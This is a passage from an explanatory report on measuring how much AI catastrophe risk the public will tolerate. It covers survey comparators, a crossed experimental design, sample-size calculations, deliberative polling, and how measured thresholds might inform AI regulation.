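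The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) addressed this problem by pairing most policies with the strongest objection to them. Likely voters preferred required safeguards to both a ban and no regulation. The report also includes statements that people could simply agree with, which drew more than 80% support. For instance, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. That result is good evidence that the idea is popular, but weak evidence of what people would give up for it.

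### Choosing a comparator

A survey can also imply the alternative through what it compares AI with. Asking whether AI should be as safe as flying, nuclear power or a medicine suggests a different standard each time, and a comparison with a rival country's AI suggests that the risk may be hard to avoid.

Flying is familiar, and its accident record is long enough to show what "safe" means in practice. Flying also shows that people will use a potentially deadly technology every day if regulators and manufacturers keep improving it. But passengers choose to fly, and they benefit from the journey. A crash kills a limited number of people, and investigators can use what they learn to prevent the next one. Extinction would also kill people who had refused to use AI, and leave nobody to learn from it. Comparing AI with flying may therefore lead respondents to accept more risk than they would if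 they thought about who had agreed to it.

**Nuclear power** is closer to AI on both points. People who live near a reactor bear a risk that others have largely chosen for them, and a serious accident can affect people far away. Lundgren and Tallberg also draw this parallel, noting that preferences about regulating nuclear energy have been very sensitive to perceived risk and major events. This sensitivity is also the main argument against the comparison. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein found that members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while a group of experts ranked it twentieth. The experts would consider "as safe as nuclear power" a strict standard, while the League members would consider it reckless, so people who gave that same answer could have very different tolerance for AI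 risk.

Comparing AI to **a medicine** makes the benefits explicit. Doctors and regulators ask whether a drug does more good than harm compared with another treatment or none, and they accept severe side effects from a cancer drug that they would not accept from a headache pill. The comparison suits questions like the Australian one that offered longer lives and a solution to climate change in return for a 1% risk of catastrophe.

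The comparison with medicine also depends on how ill the patient is. A woman with an incurable disease might see advanced AI as her only chance of survival, while her healthy son sees mostly the danger. They could each decide whether to take a medicine, but if she accepted the risk of an AI catastrophe, he would be exposed to it too. Researchers also cannot test that risk on a few volunteers before exposing everyone else.

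**A rival country's AI** is often the most realistic comparison for a national policy, because a government that stops its own companies may not stop anyone else's. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 6% if the US continues and 5% if it pauses while a rival carries on. An American who chooses to continue accepts only one extra percentage point of risk in return for the benefits of staying ahead. She may still find a 6% risk intolerable and wish that both countries would stop.

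The 5% depends on what the rival does, which weakens the comparison. If both countries would pause under an agreement and the risk would then fall to 1%, continuing would add five percentage points instead of one. A question that offers only winning or losing the race leaves out this possibility. It also lets each country use the other as a reason to continue, so both publics could accept a risk that neither would choose if it believed the other side would stop.

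In a May poll of registered voters by Fox News (2026), 51% wanted the US to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. The question was about regulation rather than a joint pause, and the result doesn't show how many people would take more or less risk under an agreement. But about half of these voters preferred coordination, which the Politico question about falling behind didn't mention.

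## How to measure tolerance separately from source and framing

Researchers could separate the effect of a risk estimate's source from the effect of its numerical value by running a crossed experiment, in which they vary the two randomly and independently.

### The crossed design

The researchers would start with a short text that stays the same in every version except for the probability and its source. It might say that advanced AI could kill everyone on Earth within 30 years, that people will live ten more years in good health if development goes ahead, and that stopping it would remove both the danger and the benefit. Each respondent would see one probability, chosen at random from 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and one of four sources (none, a named individual, a forecasting group or AI scientists), which makes 12 versions. Because number formats affect how large a risk seems, every version would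 give the probability as both a percentage and a frequency, such as "1%, or 10 in 1,000".

Real sources rarely agree on a number, so an experiment that attributes the same number to each source would have to credit some of them with figures they never gave. For example, 80,000 Hours reports that experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6%, while superforecasters put it at 1%.

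The researchers can avoid deceiving respondents by writing "Suppose a group of experienced forecasters estimated..." and explaining afterwards that the estimate was hypothetical. This differs from telling respondents to assume that the number is right, because they can still doubt a hypothetical forecaster. The people named should be ones who could believably have given any of the three figures, since a 10% estimate from a well-known sceptic would look absurd.

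For the version without a source, "one estimate is a 1% chance" would be a fairer match to "forecasters estimate a 1% chance" than "there is a 1% chance." The last wording sounds like a fact rather than an opinion, so using it would change more than the source.

Half the respondents, again chosen at random, would be told to assume that the stated probability is exactly right. Everyone would say whether they accept the risk. Those told this would also say what probability they had in mind when they answered, and the rest would say how likely they think the catastrophe really is. The order of the two questions should vary at random, because people try to stay consistent with their earlier answers. For example, someone who has just put the risk at 8% may feel obliged to refuse it.

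| Groups compared | Answer compared | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Different sources, same probability, free to doubt it | Acceptance | The whole source effect on acceptance |
| Different sources, same probability, free to doubt it | Perceived likelihood | The source effect on belief |
| Different sources, same probability, told to assume it | Acceptance | The source effect on tolerance, if people follow the instruction |
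| Different probabilities, no source, told to assume them | Acceptance | How tolerance thresholds vary across the public |
| Different probabilities, same source, free to doubt them | Perceived likelihood | How much weight people give the source |

Suppose that among people who see no source and assume the number is right, 45% accept a 0.1% risk, 30% accept 1% and 12% accept 10%. Researchers can then infer, without asking anyone to come up with a percentage, that 55% of the public have a tolerance threshold below 0.1%, 15% between 0.1% and 1%, 18% between 1% and 10%, and 12% at 10% or more.

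Suppose naming a scientist as the source lowers acceptance of the 1% risk by 12 percentage points among people who are free to doubt the number, but by only five among people who assume it is correct. Roughly five of the 12 points would then come from lower tolerance and seven from changed belief. The split is rough because a change in belief alters a person's answer only if their threshold lies between their old and new estimates.

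The comparison in the last row solves a problem from the climate experiments, where distrustful people could move furthest because they started furthest away. Random assignment gives the groups the same starting beliefs on average, so those beliefs cancel out when the groups are compared. In the log-odds model, the weight on a source is the difference between the log-odds two groups believe, divided by the difference between the log-odds they read. If people who read 0.1% typically believe 0.8%, and people who read 10% from the same source believe 3.3%, the weight is about 0.3.

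### How many people the study needs

Researchers usually plan for 80% power at the 5% level. This means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size if it exists, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. For two groups of equal size:

People per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the share who accept the risk and d is the difference to detect. When acceptance is near 50%, detecting a five-point difference requires 7.84 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,570 people per group. If the survey that Noetel describes had split its 933 Australians evenly among three sources, each group would have had 311 people, and the survey could have reliably detected only differences of about 11 points or more. It might have detected a smaller difference by luck, but failing to find one would have been weak evidence that none existed.

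The effect may be smaller than five points. In YouGov's 2023 test, mentioning the pause letter raised support by three or four points. Detecting a three-point effect takes about 4,360 people per group.

| What the researchers want to detect | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Five points between two sources | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| Five points between any two of four sources, averaged over the three probabilities | 1,570 per source | 6,280 |
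| The same, corrected for comparing three sources with none | 2,100 per source | 8,400 |
| A five-point change in one source's effect between two probabilities | 3,140 per version | 12,560 |
| A five-point change in source effects between the two instructions, with four sources | 3,140 per source and instruction | 25,120 |

The last two rows are interactions, in which one feature changes the effect of another. For instance, a scientist's name might lower acceptance of a 1% risk but make no difference at 10%, because nearly everyone refuses 10% anyway. A source effect is the difference between two groups, while an interaction is the difference between two of those differences, so it contains the random error of four groups. To estimate the interaction as precisely as the source effect, each group has to be twice as large, and there are twice as many groups, so the study needs four times as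 many people. If the interaction is only half as large as the source effect, the study needs 16 times as many.

This is a problem for the design, because separating belief from tolerance depends on an interaction. A team that can recruit only 3,140 people would do better to test two sources at two probabilities and tell everyone to assume the stated probability is correct. With 785 people per version, it could detect a five-point effect of source on tolerance, averaged over the two probabilities. The team would learn nothing about belief, but several experiments on other topics have already studied that, and hardly any have studied tolerance.

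These calculations also assume that about half the public accepts the risk. If only 10% do, a fall to 8% means a fifth of them have changed their minds, but detecting it takes about 3,200 people per group. Pilot testing can help researchers avoid probabilities that almost everyone accepts or refuses.

### Answers invented on the spot

A large sample doesn't help if people have no opinion to report. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on public attitudes and draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 2014 to 2023. Only 11% of the questions offered a "don't know" option. The review also cites a 2022 poll in which 12% of respondents claimed to know a great deal or a fair amount about a political candidate the pollsters had made up.

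Hardly anyone has had reason to decide what chance of extinction they would accept, so a survey should let people say they don't know, and researchers should report how many in each group chose that option. If naming a scientist as the source prompts unsure people to refuse the risk, the share of all respondents who accept it stays the same while the share who refuse rises. Leaving out the "don't knows" would make this look like a fall in tolerance.

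Asking the same people again a month later, without naming a source, would show how many had a settled view. Asking several questions about similar risks also gives a steadier measure than asking one, because some of the random error averages out. In the database, 65% of measures relied on a single question.

Some respondents say yes regardless of the question. Dreksler and colleagues cite a Pew finding that 4–7% of people in online polls with self-selected samples systematically give false positive answers. If 12% of a sample accepts a 10% chance of extinction, perhaps half of those answers are not sincere. The researchers could estimate how many by asking a small separate group whether they would accept a 100% chance of extinction. Careless answers also make real effects look smaller. If a tenth of respondents ignore the text, a true five-point effect will measure as 4.5 points, and the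 researchers will need about 1,940 people per group to detect it instead of 1,570.

People at the other extreme refuse every nonzero risk they are offered. Some have a very low threshold, and others object to anyone gambling with humanity. Offering "one in a billion" as a last step would separate many of the first group from the second, and asking people why they refused would help with the rest. The researchers could also offer two plans that both carry some risk, since a world without AI has dangers too. People who always refuse should stay in the results because their refusal is an answer, but no source can lower their acceptance further. If they are 40% of the sample, a five-point fall in overall acceptance means a fall of about eight points among everyone else.

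A median can hide a split in public tolerance. If 51% of people would accept no risk at all and 49% would accept a 10% risk, the median threshold is zero. If two people in every hundred switch from zero to 10%, the median becomes 10%. Reporting only the median would make this look like a dramatic change in public tolerance, although 98% of people hadn't changed their minds. Reporting the share of people who accept each level of risk would show how small the change was.

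### Choosing the names

Many respondents won't recognise the person named in the survey. If one in five does, and seeing the name lowers their acceptance by 15 points but has no effect on anyone else, the average effect is three points. That average is the right figure for predicting how the general public would react to a headline, but it is a poor guide to how people react to a name they recognise.

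To study the people who recognise a name, researchers would do better to ask everyone about a list of names a week earlier, and then compare those who recognise the name across all the groups. The list should include an invented name to catch people who claim to recognise names they don't know. If researchers instead dropped people who don't recognise the name from the named group alone, that group would no longer resemble the group that saw no source, because people who recognise AI scientists probably follow AI news. Adding a description, such as "a Nobel prizewinner", tells participants more about the person, but their answers may then reflect the prize as well as the person.

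People can also react to a name out of party loyalty. Dreksler and colleagues cite an October 2023 poll in which 78% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported President Biden's executive order on AI. The poll can't show how much of that gap came from the order and how much from Biden. In an experiment on acceptable risk, a politically divisive name could raise acceptance by ten points in one party and lower it by ten in the other, so the average effect would be zero. Researchers should record party preference before showing the name, split each party evenly across the versions, and choose names with a range of political associations. Testing whether two parties react differently means testing another interaction, so detecting a five-point difference would take about 12,560 people, even with just one name and a group that saw no source.

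A study can't reliably estimate the average effect of naming an individual from one name, even if every respondent recognizes it and politics has no influence. If people respond differently to estimates from Geoffrey Hinton and a forecasting group, the difference may be due to Hinton's reputation, accent or Nobel Prize. Suppose the effects of different names vary with a standard deviation of six points. Using one name then leaves an uncertainty of about ±12 points in the average effect, however many people take part. Using nine names reduces it to about ±4. The same applies to the other categories, so the study needs several forecasting groups and several ways of describing scientists, though each respondent would still see only one source.

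The organisation running the survey is also a source. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a public consultation whose organisers told potential participants that the results would inform decisions at leading AI companies, and that the researchers wanted to build AI in line with the public's values. That was honest and may have encouraged people to take part, but it could also put off anyone who thinks nobody should build advanced AI. An invitation to "a survey about technology" would be more neutral. Researchers could also randomise whether people learn the sponsor's name before or after they answer.

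Sponsors can also affect what the public hears by publishing only the results they like. Registering the main comparisons before the fieldwork and publishing every question and result afterwards guards against this.

### Quick answers and informed ones

Someone who spends 30 seconds on a question about extinction may answer differently after a weekend of discussion. The best-known way to measure this change is a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains, organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced reading, bring them together in small groups where they can question experts who disagree, and then repeat the survey. Average opinions often change substantially, and participants learn facts about the subject. Political divisions on complex policy questions can also narrow significantly,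 though this is less likely when an issue has become part of people's identity.

There is reasonable evidence that deliberation changes opinions, but much less that it makes them more stable. Dreksler and colleagues report that participants' views could change frequently in experiments in democratic input to AI funded by OpenAI. People may also become more confident in their opinions without those opinions becoming more stable. At the Harvard talk, Kestin and Soares found that confidence rose most among people who had known little about the subject, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. But they surveyed the audience only just before and just after the event, so their results can't show whether these people felt the same a month later.

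Before the event, people who knew a lot about AI risk and people who knew little gave similar estimates. Afterwards, those who had known less tended to give higher ones. The event lacked the small groups and balanced reading of a deliberative poll, but its result is a reason not to assume that the same information leads everyone to the same answer.

The Collective Intelligence Project's consultation falls between a quick survey and deliberation. Over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 Americans compared pairs of statements about how to make AI safe and could add their own. Participants wrote 44 of the 136 statements on the final list, including all of the top five. Statements about oversight and good governance ranked above statements about any particular danger. Six participants then discussed their concerns with OpenAI, and one compared relying on AI to using satellite navigation and no longer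 learning the way.

The ranking measured priorities, not acceptance. The organisers also removed statements they couldn't act on, such as the view that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". That made sense for a project meant to guide a company's safety tests, but in a study of tolerance the same rule would exclude the people who accept the least risk.

Deliberation also reintroduces source effects, because participants in a deliberative poll meet experts, watch how they behave under questioning and learn where they work. If the most persuasive expert is also the most worried, the group may leave with a higher estimate of the risk, a lower tolerance for it, or both. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign different experts to many groups.

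Few organisations could afford enough groups. Dreksler and colleagues list assemblies on AI with 40, 60 and 200 participants. Splitting the largest in half and comparing the halves would have reliably detected only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. The same split of Meta's forum on chatbots, which had 1,545 people in four countries, could have detected a difference of about seven points if everyone had answered independently. But people's answers become more alike when they talk to one another. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1 between members' answers, 1,545 people provide about as much information as 810 separate respondents, and the smallest detectable difference rises to about ten points.

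AI moderators might bias the sample in discussions of AI risk. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by humans, and that seeing AI as risky lowered their willingness. If the most worried people stayed away, the public would look more tolerant than it is. Human moderators would be safer, even if they limited the number of participants. Some researchers hope that AI could moderate discussions cheaply enough to include far more people.

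Averages can hide disagreement after deliberation as well as before it. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a December 2024 workshop on AI regulation held by vTaiwan, a public consultation project in Taiwan. For each of five statements, the researchers reported the average opinion before and after the discussion, the share of people who changed their minds, and the spread of opinion afterwards divided by the spread beforehand. A ratio below one means that opinions moved closer together. In a study of acceptable risk, the same figures would let researchers distinguish a group that agreed on a threshold of 0.1% from one that split between zero and 10%.

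The most practical plan is to run the large crossed survey first, then invite a random subset of respondents to deliberate and survey everyone again. The answers of people who weren't invited would show how much opinion had drifted in the meantime. If a scientist's name lowered acceptance by eight points in the first survey but the gap vanished after deliberation, the gap probably reflected a quick reaction to the name. If the gap remained, it would be harder to dismiss as a quick reaction.

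### What a measured threshold could decide

Aviation regulators set the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI companies mostly set their own limits and express them as capabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that a company may promise extra safeguards, or a halt, once a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon. These limits are based on what a model can do and don't measure how likely it is to hurt anyone.

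In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed experts on who should set such limits. Between September and October 2024, 166 of the 379 people they invited rated some or all of 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people should set thresholds | 1.08 |
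| Governments and AI companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set them | −1.43 |
| Research institutions should provide input | 1.43 |
| The people most affected by the risks should provide input | 1.04 |
| The public should provide input | 0.66 |

The experts ranked the public last among the six groups that might provide input, and some doubted that ordinary people know enough about the technology to contribute much. But they rated input from the people most affected considerably higher, and in the case of extinction, those people are the public.

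The experts were neutral (−0.02) on basing limits on the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving. They were judging whether to infer tolerance from behaviour, as Starr did, not whether to ask people directly. Their support for the other methods was lukewarm, at 0.63 for expert opinion, 0.61 for limits from other industries and 0.59 for weighing costs against benefits. Most of the respondents were policy specialists or AI researchers, so the results don't show what the public thinks about its own role.

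The first argument for using public tolerance is that skill in estimating a risk gives nobody special authority over how much of it others should bear. Companies have the least claim to decide, because they profit from going ahead. The experts strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44).

A public limit could also stop standards from slipping. *Open Problems* describes how companies increasingly judge a new model by the risk it adds to a baseline, which may be a competitor's model or their own previous one. Total risk can then keep growing even if each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. A limit on total risk set by people outside the industry wouldn't move with the baseline.

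Turning that limit into a rule for companies would take several more steps. If the public accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per decade from all AI together, and companies released 50 advanced models in that time with equal and independent risks, each model could have a risk of at most about 1 in 50,000. Someone would still have to work out which capabilities push a model's risk above that figure. The experts agreed (1.23) that the lack of reliable ways to estimate risk makes this difficult.

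Even if a survey removed all source effects from the public's answer, the limit's effect would still depend on whose estimate the regulator used. A limit of 1% would permit AI development under the sceptical forecasters' estimate of 0.12% but forbid it under the concerned experts' estimate of 20%.

A more basic objection is that an unstable answer can't serve as a limit. If people's tolerance drops when a scientist's name appears, or changes a thousandfold when they answer in odds, it's hard to justify treating any one number as the public's real threshold. Companies and campaigners would each commission surveys worded to suit them. Engineers can't design to a limit that depends on who wrote the questionnaire, and a court might refuse to enforce it.

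This objection is strong against a single number from a single survey, but weaker against a range based on many versions of the question. Regulators in other industries often use two limits. They forbid risks above the upper limit, allow risks below the lower one without further precautions, and require companies to reduce risks in between as far as is reasonably practicable. Experts in the survey by Schuett and colleagues supported all three parts of this approach, with ratings of 1.25, 0.91 and 0.90.

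The crossed experiment could supply both limits. The upper limit would be the lowest risk that a majority refuses whatever the source, wording or answer format. The lower limit would be the highest risk that a majority accepts under all those conditions. If opinion is unstable, the gap between the limits will be wide. Suppose a majority always refuses a 1% risk and always accepts one in ten million, but the result depends on the wording everywhere in between. The survey couldn't then help a regulator choose between a limit of one in a thousand and one in a million, but it would still give grounds to reject 1%.

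Using majorities in this way leaves out the minority, who can't opt out of an AI catastrophe. A government might therefore treat a risk as tolerable only if at least two-thirds of the public accept it. A survey can't determine the right proportion, because that depends on how much protection a minority deserves.

Exceeding a limit could also trigger a closer examination instead of an automatic ban. The experts were evenly balanced (0.00) on a strict rule that a system above a risk threshold may not be released, mainly because they distrusted the risk estimates. They strongly supported (1.49) examining such a system more closely before its release. A rough measure of public tolerance is better suited to triggering that examination, where an error would cause a delay and an investigation. The measure would also need updating. In one project from OpenAI's programme, 85% of participants wanted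 AI policies revised regularly as new issues arise and understanding improves.
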